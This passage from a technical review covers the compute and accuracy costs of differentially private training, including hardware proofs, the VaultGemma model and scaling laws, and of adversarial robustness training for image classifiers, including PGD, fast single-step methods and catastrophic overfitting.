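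*Towards TEE-Certified DP* therefore leaves the training on an ordinary GPU and uses the protected CPU to check random steps. The GPU must submit its clipped gradient before the CPU reveals whether it will check that step and which noise the GPU must add. If the CPU checks 10% of the steps, the chance of catching a company that cheats is 99.5% if it cheats on 50 steps (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) and 41% if it cheats on five. In the attacks tested in the paper, cheating on fewer than 50 steps brought little or no gain in accuracy, but other attacks might do better.

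Language models took 4.4% to 14.9% longer to train when 10% of the steps were checked, and up to 30.2% longer when 15% were. For the image network, checking 2% of the steps added 13.0% to the training time, and checking 5% added 30.6%. These are measurements on real hardware, an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU and a server with AMD processors, but the increases are again relative to private training without proof.

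### Noise for small devices

Accelerators in small devices often have no CPU to generate noise, and DiVa's design doesn't include a noise generator either. Ganesan, Karyofyllis and colleagues (2023), in *DINAR*, modeled a small version of DiVa with 16 by 16 units and compared two ways of adding one. A circuit that generates noise on the chip increased area by 9.38% and energy use by 8.15%. The DINAR method, which reads random entries from a table of precomputed noise values, increased them by only 0.4% and 0.2%. Both methods slowed training by 0.49%. *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware* (Ganesan, 2024) presents the DINAR method under the name AESIR.

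The saving may weaken the privacy guarantee. DINAR reads eight stored values at a time and shuffles them. The circuit chooses the order with three random bits, so it can produce only eight orders, not the 40,320 the paper counts. A table of 524,288 values has 65,536 groups of eight, and with eight orders per group, each read has about 524,000 possible outcomes. An attacker who obtained the table could try them all. The usual privacy proof assumes fresh, independent noise, so it doesn't cover this case.

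### Adversarial training in 8-bit arithmetic

Adversarial training benefits from faster arithmetic, though it needs no noise generator or separate gradients. Recent GPUs support FP8, a family of 8-bit number formats, and Ganesan reports that some of these GPUs run FP8 arithmetic up to 15 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. But FP8 rounds very small gradients to zero.

Ganesan's method, EMPATIC, groups similar images and uses one image in each group as a base. For a layer with weights W, it relies on the identity

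Wx = Wx₀ + W(x − x₀)

where x₀ belongs to the base image and x to another image in the group. The program computes the first term in 16-bit arithmetic, once per group. It computes the second in FP8, after scaling up the small differences so that fewer of them round to zero. In the backward pass, EMPATIC does this only for the gradients that the attack needs, and leaves the weight updates in higher precision.

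Ganesan found accuracy comparable to 16-bit training, but had no GPU with FP8 support and so couldn't measure the speedup. If FP8 halved the time of each attack step, training with ten attack steps and one update would take about 6 units of time instead of 11. The method also has to train a separate network to judge which images are similar before it can group them.

Nvidia promotes FP8 for ordinary training too, so the overhead factor may not fall even if adversarial training becomes cheaper.

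### Reasons for a chip maker to build it

None of these designs is a product made for private or adversarial training. KAIST announced that its team had built DiVa as a chip, but the later studies that used DiVa simulated or modeled it. DataGuard and DINAR exist only as simulations and circuit designs. Cocoon's memory board is a working prototype, and Cocoon's software runs on ordinary GPUs without it. The proof system needs no new hardware.

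Chip makers have shown some interest. Five of Cocoon's nine authors work for the memory maker SK hynix. AMD employees co-wrote DataGuard and its earlier version, *DPWatch*. Graphcore's *Differential Privacy and AI* advertises private training as a use for the company's existing chips. But research papers and advertising cost far less than a new chip, so they don't show that a company expects enough buyers for one.

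The near-memory board has the best commercial case because its prototype also contains circuits for database queries and other machine-learning work, so SK hynix could sell such a board to customers who never use private training. DataGuard takes up so little chip area that a few customers in health care or finance might justify it, although designing and testing it would cost money. DiVa is harder to justify because it changes the main arithmetic grid to fix a problem that software has already reduced. Chips that support FP8 are already on the market because FP8 speeds up ordinary training.

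## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost, and can computation or data buy it back?

Larger batches, more data and starting from a model already trained on public data can each recover some of the accuracy that clipping and noise take away. Faster software and chips shorten private training but don't recover accuracy. Researchers have proved how much accuracy any private method must lose when the loss function is convex, but most of the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

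### The lower bound for convex losses

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved the limit on private training with convex losses. They assumed that the parameters stay within a region of fixed size and that no example's loss changes faster than a fixed rate as the parameters move. Excess loss is the average training loss of the private model minus the lowest possible average. For every (ε, δ)-private method with δ well below 1/n, there is a dataset on which, with probability at least 1/3,

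excess loss ≥ c · min(1, √p / (εn))

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of examples and c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The loss is scaled so that the excess can't be much larger than 1.

The proof uses a simple learning problem in which each record is a list of p yes-or-no answers, coded as plus or minus 1/√p, and the loss is lowest when the parameters point in the same direction as the sum of all the records. A model with a low loss therefore reveals the average answer to each of the p questions. Earlier work had shown that no private method can publish all these averages with an error much below √p/(εn). A private learner with a loss below the bound can't exist, because it would reveal the averages more accurately than that.

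For a model with 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, the bound, leaving out the constant, is 100/10,000 = 0.01 with 10,000 examples and 0.0001 with a million. Even without privacy, limited data can leave the loss on new cases about 1/√n above the best possible, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples and 0.001 for a million. With a million examples, privacy may therefore add less error than the limited sample does.

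Bassily and colleagues nearly reach the bound with a private method that takes n² steps, each on one randomly chosen example. Computation can therefore bring a private model's error down to the bound, but reducing it further requires more data or a larger ε.

The bound doesn't settle how much accuracy a neural network must lose, because the theorem requires a convex loss and shows only that some dataset is this hard, not that photographs or English text are. The number of parameters can also overstate the difficulty. *The Power of Sampling* (2021) cites results for some linear models, with no limit on the parameters, in which p is replaced by the rank of the data, the number of independent directions in which the examples vary. If a model has a million parameters but its data vary in only 100 directions, replacing p with the rank reduces the square root from 1,000 to 10.

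### Rare cases and memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a different reason to expect a loss of accuracy, which can also apply to neural networks. He defined the memorization of a training example as the difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr[correct label for xᵢ, trained with example i] − Pr[correct label for xᵢ, trained without it]

The difference is large if the model gets the example right only because the example was in the training data.

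Suppose a class such as "bird" consists of many small groups, such as a certain species seen from below. A few groups are common and many are rare. In a training set of n examples, some groups appear exactly once. Such a group may hardly ever appear again, or it may make up about 1/n of all future cases, and one example isn't enough to tell which. A model that ignores all these single examples will get many future cases from the second kind of group wrong, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize them all, including those from groups that will hardly ever appear again.

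Feldman's main result puts a price on each example that the model fails to fit:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

τ₁ is the average share of future cases that belong to a group seen exactly once. Feldman worked it out for 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each missed example then costs at least 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. A model that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, so its error would be about 22%.

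The argument assumes that the group frequencies have a long tail and that the learner is not given them in advance. It also assumes that a rare group's label is hard to predict from the other groups, since otherwise memorizing it would be unnecessary, and that fitting one example helps predict the labels of other members of its group.

Differential privacy directly limits memorization. Suppose a model would label a certain photograph correctly 10% of the time without training on it. Gomez and colleagues computed ceilings that imply adding the photograph to the training data can raise this to at most 61% at ε = 8 and roughly 15% at ε = 1. Training on the photograph therefore barely helps at ε = 1, while the ceiling at ε = 8 allows a good deal of memorization, although the noise may prevent the model from memorizing that much.

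More data helps because differential privacy limits the influence of each example rather than that of a whole group. With ten times as much data, a group that appeared once appears about ten times, and the model can learn it without relying on any single example. But the larger dataset will also contain new groups that appear only once. The accuracy loss shifts to these rarer groups, which is one reason it affects some groups of people more than others.

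According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later studies confirmed the argument for image classification and language tasks, but it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases, so Feldman's estimate may sometimes be too low.

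### Large batches

DP-SGD divides both the sum of the clipped gradients and the added noise by the batch size B, so the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of σC/B. The noise vector across all p parameters has a length of about σC√p/B, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most C.

For the ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, √p is about 3,350. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise has a length of about 13 for a batch of 256 and 0.2 for a batch of 16,384. In the smaller batch, the noise is at least 13 times as long as the gradient it is added to.

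A larger batch includes each person's data more often, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same. At first σ rises much more slowly than the batch size, so the noise per example falls. Beyond a certain batch size, σ has to rise almost in proportion, and the noise per example barely falls. According to *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, this threshold grows roughly with N√(ε/T), where N is the number of people in the data and T is the number of steps. Doubling the number of people can therefore make batches twice as large worthwhile.

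Using small batches with very little noise instead does not protect privacy well, even though each batch is then unlikely to include a given person's data. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) proved that for one epoch of M steps with shuffled batches, the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or an attacker can gain a substantial advantage. With 10,000 steps, the minimum is 0.23. Below it, the strongest attacker can tell whether a record was in the data with false alarm and miss rates both at about 27% or less, and ε is at least about 1. A million steps lower the minimum only to 0.19.

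The same limit holds for Poisson subsampling, up to a constant factor. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the standard assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update, so a guarantee against a weaker attacker might need less noise. The limit applies only to σ, but accuracy depends more on σ/B, which a developer can still reduce with larger batches.

Large batches take more computation. In ordinary training, a developer can use smaller batches and more steps, over a wide range, without changing the result much. But private training adds noise once per batch, so splitting 1,000 examples into ten batches of 100 adds noise ten times instead of once.

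### Private training on CIFAR-10

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed how much accuracy earlier programs had lost unnecessarily. They trained a 40-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and added one change at a time:

| Training program | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| No normalization, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
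| + group normalization | 66.3% |
| + batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| + weight standardization | 71.2% |
| + 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| + averaging the parameters over training | 79.7% |

Group normalization rescales the values inside the network separately for each image. Batch normalization, the usual method, mixes information from different images, so clipping can't limit the influence of any one of them. The altered copies are shifted or mirrored versions of an image. The program averages the gradients of all 16 copies before clipping, so together they have no more influence than one image, and the privacy guarantee stays the same.

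Of the 29 points gained, 18 came from changes that need almost no extra computation. The other 11 came from the larger batches and the altered copies, which need much more computation.

For their best result, De and colleagues used batches of 16,384 images with 32 copies of each, or 524,288 gradient calculations per step. That is 2,048 times as many as in the first row of the table. The model reached 81.4% on the official test images, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier result, which had a slightly stricter ε of 7.5. A 16-layer network with an eighth as many gradient calculations per step reached 78.7%, 2.7 points below their best result.

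The same kind of network reaches more than 95% accuracy without differential privacy, so the gap at ε = 8 is about 14 points. Most of the 30-point loss that Kandakatla measured at ε = 8 was therefore avoidable. The gap is much wider at stricter settings, where accuracy was 73.5% at ε = 4, 65.9% at ε = 2 and 56.8% at ε = 1.

In these results, the 40-layer network was more accurate than the 16-layer one at every ε above 1, which also weakens a common reading of the convex bound, that private training needs small models. At ε = 1, however, an earlier method with hand-designed image features beat both, with 60.3% accuracy.

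Soon afterwards, another group combined these techniques with its own normalization method and reached 82.5%. Later gains came from starting with features learned from randomly generated images, which contain nobody's data. Small improvements are hard to judge because the noise makes results vary between runs. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* warns that a single lucky run can look like progress, and that repeating runs is burdensome because private training is so slow. De and colleagues reported the median of five runs, but did not count the privacy loss from tuning.

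Changes that improve private training on CIFAR-10 don't reliably help with medical images. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, tried the same sequence of changes at ε = 3 on chest X-rays and on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. Increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 helped in 80% of the X-ray experiments but not with the retinal photographs. The retinal dataset is about a sixth as large, so with a fixed number of epochs the larger batches left too few training steps. Using altered copies of each image generally helped with X-rays and hurt with retinal photographs.

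### Public pretraining

The largest gains come from training a model on public data without privacy and then fine-tuning it on the private data with DP-SGD. De and colleagues measured the effect on two datasets:

| Private data | Public data | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.8% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | None | Not reported | 32.4% |
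| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 86.7% |

ImageNet is a collection of 1.3 million labeled photographs, and JFT-4B is an internal Google dataset of 4 billion. Without differential privacy, fine-tuning the model pretrained on JFT-4B on ImageNet gave 88.5% accuracy. Privacy lowered this by only 1.8 points at ε = 8 and 4.7 points at the stricter ε = 0.5. The pretrained model already recognizes most shapes and textures, so the private data are needed only to adjust it.

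But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so ε does not measure the privacy risk from pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's technical report on a private language model, argues that this can create a false sense of security, following a critique by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini. Web data contain personal information that people posted by mistake, or that others posted about them. A model may memorize this information in pretraining, and private fine-tuning does not erase it. Even when the information is public, the person it describes may not have agreed to have a model repeat it.

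The benchmarks may also exaggerate the benefit, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both show everyday objects. Mokhtari and colleagues tested a large model pretrained on two billion captioned web images. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without any training on it. On the X-rays its AUC was 59%, and on the retinal photographs 51%, where 50% is guessing. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

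Pretraining still helped with the retinal photographs once the models were fine-tuned. At ε = 8, a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch had an AUC of 57.7%, and one pretrained on ImageNet had 80.8%. Without privacy, the pretrained network reached 83.6%, which suggests that privacy lowered AUC by about 3 points. But the best non-private system reached 95.1%. Comparing a private model only with its own non-private version can therefore hide most of the gap between it and the best model a hospital could use without privacy.

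### Scaling laws for private language models

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and from the data and computation used to train it. Developers use such laws to decide how to spend a fixed amount of computation. For the scaling study mentioned above, Google researchers trained BERT models of different sizes at 18 noise levels and without noise. They counted computation as

C = 6 · M · B · S · T

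where M is the number of parameters, B the batch size, S the length of each text in tokens (words or word fragments) and T the number of steps. This leaves out the extra time that clipping takes at each step.

With a fixed compute budget C, halving the model allows batches twice as large, and private training benefits more from large batches. The best private model is therefore typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. At 10²² operations, it has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, good private settings use 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule for ordinary training is 20.

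The study reports that well-chosen settings reduce computation by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with poorly chosen private settings, not with ordinary training. In one comparison, a well-chosen run with 2 × 10¹⁸ operations matched the best of three standard configurations that each used 10¹⁹. The reduction was more than 100-fold compared with a large model of roughly the size that the non-private laws recommend.

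Extra computation stops helping at some point, and that point depends on ε and on the number of people in the data. The table shows the computation beyond which the loss hardly falls, and the best model at that point:

| People in the data | ε | Useful computation (operations) | Best model size (parameters) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 5.89 |
| 1 million | 16 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 3.61 |
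| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 70 million | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 16 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.36 |

A developer with data from a million people and ε = 1 gains almost nothing from computation beyond 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Using data from ten times as many people lowers the loss by almost as much as raising ε from 1 to 16. Since ε = 16 gives little formal protection, more data is the better way to improve the model for developers who can get it. But the extra data help only with much more computation. Going from 1 million to 10 million people at ε = 1 increases the amount of useful computation about 136-fold.

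The exact numbers are uncertain. The researchers trained with batches of 1,024 and calculated the results for larger ones, assuming that only the noise per example matters. When they tested that assumption, smaller batches sometimes reached a lower loss at the same noise, and they couldn't explain why. They also studied only one family of models, trained from scratch.

### VaultGemma

Google used an improved version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, which it trained entirely with DP-SGD at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss, which is good evidence that the method also works for a larger model of a different kind.

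Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its TPUv6e chips. The average batch had 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or about 530 million tokens, so the run processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the 13 trillion in the dataset. Google trained Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of about the same size, on about 2 trillion tokens. VaultGemma processed more than 26 times as many, and its training steps were also slower than those of non-private training.

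Most of this computation was used to reduce the noise. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, a billion parameters and a clipping length of 1, the noise in each averaged gradient had a length of about 0.04. With a batch of 512, it would have been about 38. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) notes that noise usually outweighs the gradient in private training, but with extremely large batches, clipping becomes the main difference from ordinary training.

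The model is still far less capable than its non-private counterpart. The table compares its scores on four standard tests with those of Gemma 3 1B and GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
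| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three of the six tests with a GPT-2 score and trails on the rest. Its largest lead is 5 points, while its two largest deficits are 13 and 9. Google is therefore slightly generous in concluding that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

The gap to Gemma 3 is widest on trivia, at 28.5 points. This fits Feldman's argument, because many trivia answers appear in few documents, and a private model can't rely on any single document. But part of the gap comes from Gemma 3's later improvements rather than from privacy, since VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

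In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of memorization. Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages.

VaultGemma's report calls it the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. In January 2026, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* cited it as the first such language model with a billion parameters. Researchers have fine-tuned larger models with differential privacy, including the 13-billion-parameter code model in the study by Catal and colleagues, but the data originally used to train those models had no such protection.

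VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or person. A long document fills several sequences, and the sampling method could include the same document up to seven times, with Google counting each copy as a separate record. A document of 4,096 tokens that appears seven times takes up at least 28 sequences. Adding up ε across them gives 56 for the whole document, which is no meaningful protection, though the true figure may be lower because simple addition assumes the worst case. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages has even less protection. The guarantee also excludes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because Google built it without differential privacy.

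Protecting all of each person's data at this scale would require a dataset that very few organizations have. The scaling study estimates that making the best use of a billion-parameter private model would take text from about a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations. At that ε, the guarantee would be at the edge of what Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable.

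## How much computation does adversarial training need?

Training with a ten-step PGD attack should take roughly 8 to 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Faster methods take at most twice as much as ordinary training, but some of them can suddenly stop working partway through training. Extra computation improves robustness only slowly.

### The cost of an attack step

If a forward pass counts as one unit of computation and a full backward pass as two, a step of ordinary training takes three units.

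PGD needs no parameter gradients, so an attack step takes a forward pass and only half of the backward pass, or two units. With K attack steps followed by one update, the overhead factor is

(2K + 3) / 3

which gives 7.7 for ten steps. A program that also computes the parameter gradients during the attack, and then discards them, uses three units per attack step. The factor is then K + 1, or 11 for ten steps.

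Many of the most robust models use a variant called TRADES, which adds a penalty when the model's outputs for the original and altered images differ. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted 27 units for a TRADES step with a ten-step attack, 9 times as many as for an ordinary step. The attack takes 20 units, and comparing the two outputs and updating the model takes the other 7.

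Measured times fit this arithmetic well. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, training with two attack steps took 2,053 and training with seven took 5,157. Each attack step added about 621 minutes, or 77% of the ordinary time, which is between the 67% and 100% that the two formulas predict. At that rate, training with ten steps would take 8.7 times as long as ordinary training.

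Kandakatla's factor of 4.07 for ten steps is less than half of this. The attack could have run only about four steps, or it could have run all ten if 54% to 69% of the ordinary run went to work that the attack did not repeat. If that work was slow data loading, speeding it up would raise the factor toward 8 to 11.

For the text model, even a factor of 1.05 would mean that the network's arithmetic made up less than 1% of the ordinary run, so the program probably ran few or no attack steps.

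Hasan and colleagues measured a factor of 3.2 to 3.3 for a single-step attack on two CPUs, although the expected factor was 1.7 to 2. They may have trained on both the original and the altered images, which would raise the expected factor to about 3.

### "Free" adversarial training

Ordinary training already runs a backward pass for every batch, and extending that pass to the pixels takes little extra work. Shafahi and colleagues used this to get the attack almost for nothing:

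1. Add the current change r to the images in the batch, and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the parameters with their gradients from this pass.
3. Update r with the pixel gradients from the same pass, and cut it back to the allowed limit.
4. Repeat this on the same batch until it has had m rounds, then move to the next batch with r as the starting point.

The program divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of updates stays the same. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. Robust accuracy is the accuracy against a 20-step attack with ten random starts.

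| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, seven steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

On ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255, free training took about two days on four P100 GPUs. It raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 43.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.0% to 64.4%. But it did not always match PGD. With a limit of 4/255, free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy, while training with two PGD steps reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long.

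### Single-step training

Free training takes about as much computation as ordinary training only if the ordinary run is slow. By 2019, developers had found ways to train ordinary CIFAR-10 models in minutes instead of 13 hours. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) applied these techniques to adversarial training and went back to FGSM, the one-step attack. Its program changes each pixel by a random amount within the limit, takes one large gradient step, cuts the result back to the limit and updates the model.

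They timed several methods on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. With the faster recipe, they measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy:

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, PGD with seven steps | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Original program, free training | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| Faster recipe, PGD with seven steps | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Faster recipe, free training | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
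| Faster recipe, single step | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Total training time fell by a factor of almost 800, but going from seven attack steps to one accounts for a factor of only 2.8. The rest comes from a different network, far fewer epochs and lower-precision arithmetic. Most of these changes would also speed up ordinary training, so the overhead factor fell much less than the training time. An epoch of free training takes about as long as an ordinary one, so the times per epoch imply overhead factors of about 8 for seven steps and 1.9 for one, consistent with the K + 1 formula.

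In Wong and colleagues' longer runs, seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the best single-step run reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. They nevertheless concluded that single-step training is as effective as PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Without the random start, Wong and colleagues got a model with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, a failure they called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it during a training run on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against the single-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing only with the training attack would therefore have missed the failure.

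A single large step finds the worst allowed change only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the allowed range. This is roughly true early in training. Later, training can lower the loss at the point where the single step lands while leaving it high along the way. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a model that had collapsed. Single-step attacks of size 2/255 fooled the model far more often than those of size 6/255. PGD takes several smaller steps, so it finds the high points in between.

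Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help because they make the altered images more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by limiting the variety in PGD training, requiring every color value to change by the full 8/255, either up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety made no difference. They found that random starts make the average change smaller, and the loss is closer to a straight line over a shorter distance. Reducing the step from 8/255 to 7/255 without random starts gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with them.

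Random starts only postpone the collapse in robust accuracy. With a limit of 10/255, robust accuracy still fell to 0%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 at the usual limit. The runs that Wong and colleagues timed lasted 15 epochs, so they ended well before epoch 70.

### Newer single-step methods

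Researchers have since proposed many ways to prevent the collapse, and some of them take nearly as long as PGD. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 fast methods using the same network, the same 100 epochs and no extra data. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test. These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

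| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM (larger random start) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign (penalty for bent loss surfaces) | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| NuAT (penalty for inconsistent outputs) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
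| PGD with parameter averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD. The single-step method NuAT clearly beats plain PGD, but PGD with parameter averaging is the fairer comparison because the benchmark's standard settings include averaging. NuAT comes within 0.4 points of PGD with averaging and takes 42% as long to train. Pan and Yao did not time ordinary training, but if single-step training with a random start takes 1.7 to 2 times as long as ordinary training, NuAT takes about 2.6 to 3.1 times as long and PGD about 6.2 to 7.4 times as long.

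Some methods were unstable, which the averages don't show. Over three runs, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 5 percentage points for single-step training with a random start and 25 for ELLE, another method that penalizes curved loss surfaces. At least one ELLE run therefore probably collapsed.

A method that works on CIFAR-10 may also fail on other images. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples. N-FGSM had 74.9% clean accuracy but only 1.9% robust accuracy, while their own method, SORA, reached 84.9% clean and 35.5% robust accuracy. They searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10.

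SORA adjusts the size of the attack step to the shape of the loss surface. It compares the pixel gradients before and after the attack step. When the two point in similar directions, the surface is nearly flat and a large step is safe; otherwise SORA takes smaller steps. Training already does almost all the work of computing both gradients, so the comparison adds very little computation. It also gives early warning of failure. In one run, the gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before robust accuracy collapsed.

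Because fast methods can collapse, a developer has to check the model regularly with a multi-step attack, and may have to tune the settings again for each new dataset. This extra work and any failed runs reduce the computation saved.

### How far more computation helps

Fast methods make a given level of robustness cheaper. Whether a large budget can buy much more robustness is a separate question. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the number of epochs and other settings. They took the best model at each level of computation and fitted

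robust accuracy = 50.86 · (computation)^0.01

With this exponent, ten times as much computation raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Estimated carbon emissions grew with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in computation would raise them about ninefold. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that computation helps much less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. For ordinary training, they rely on earlier studies rather than matched runs of their own.

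The exponent is probably too pessimistic. Their training sets had at most a million additional images, all generated by a model, so most of the extra computation went into larger networks and more passes over the same data. They also could not reproduce a published result of 63.6%, getting 59.9% with what they believed were the same settings.

Bartoldson and colleagues increased the amount of data along with the size of the network. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss as

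L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. These values apply to generated images that are statistically identical to real ones. Worse images raise the constant 0.48. The loss combines errors on original and altered images.

Adversarial training of an image network takes about 7,822 · N · D operations, where N is the number of parameters. The usual estimate for language models is 6 · N · D, where D counts tokens. The multiplier is larger for the image network because it uses each parameter at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter, and a training step takes as much work as 27 forward passes.

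Increasing the number of parameters (N) and the number of images (D) at about the same rate gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. For 100 million parameters and 100 million perfect images, the formula predicts a loss of 0.70, which corresponds to about 73% robust accuracy. Making both ten times as large takes 100 times the computation and raises robust accuracy to about 80%. With unlimited parameters and perfect images, the loss falls to 0.48 and robust accuracy levels off near 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, it would level off at about 84%.

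Earlier developers had used too little data and networks that were too large. With the same training budget as the previous best model, a network with less than a third as many parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous best. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) had also made networks deeper and narrower, which halved the number of parameters without reducing robustness.

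Bartoldson and colleagues' best model has 366 million parameters and reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. Training it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations by their formula. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, training their best model would take about 40 days on one H100.

To measure human performance, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best model. Their average accuracy across the whole test set was 90.5%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or made it look like something else. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy was 79.5% and the human average was 96.5%. Part of the model's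 apparent gap to perfect robustness therefore comes from invalid images, for which reasonable answers can be counted as wrong.

The agreement between the human score and the predicted limit of 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the limit comes from extending a curve to a billion times more computation than any run used. The human score comes from three people who also made mistakes on the unaltered images, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. The formula is more reliable for amounts of computation close to those in the study, where it correctly predicted which settings would work well.

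### The leading models and their generated data

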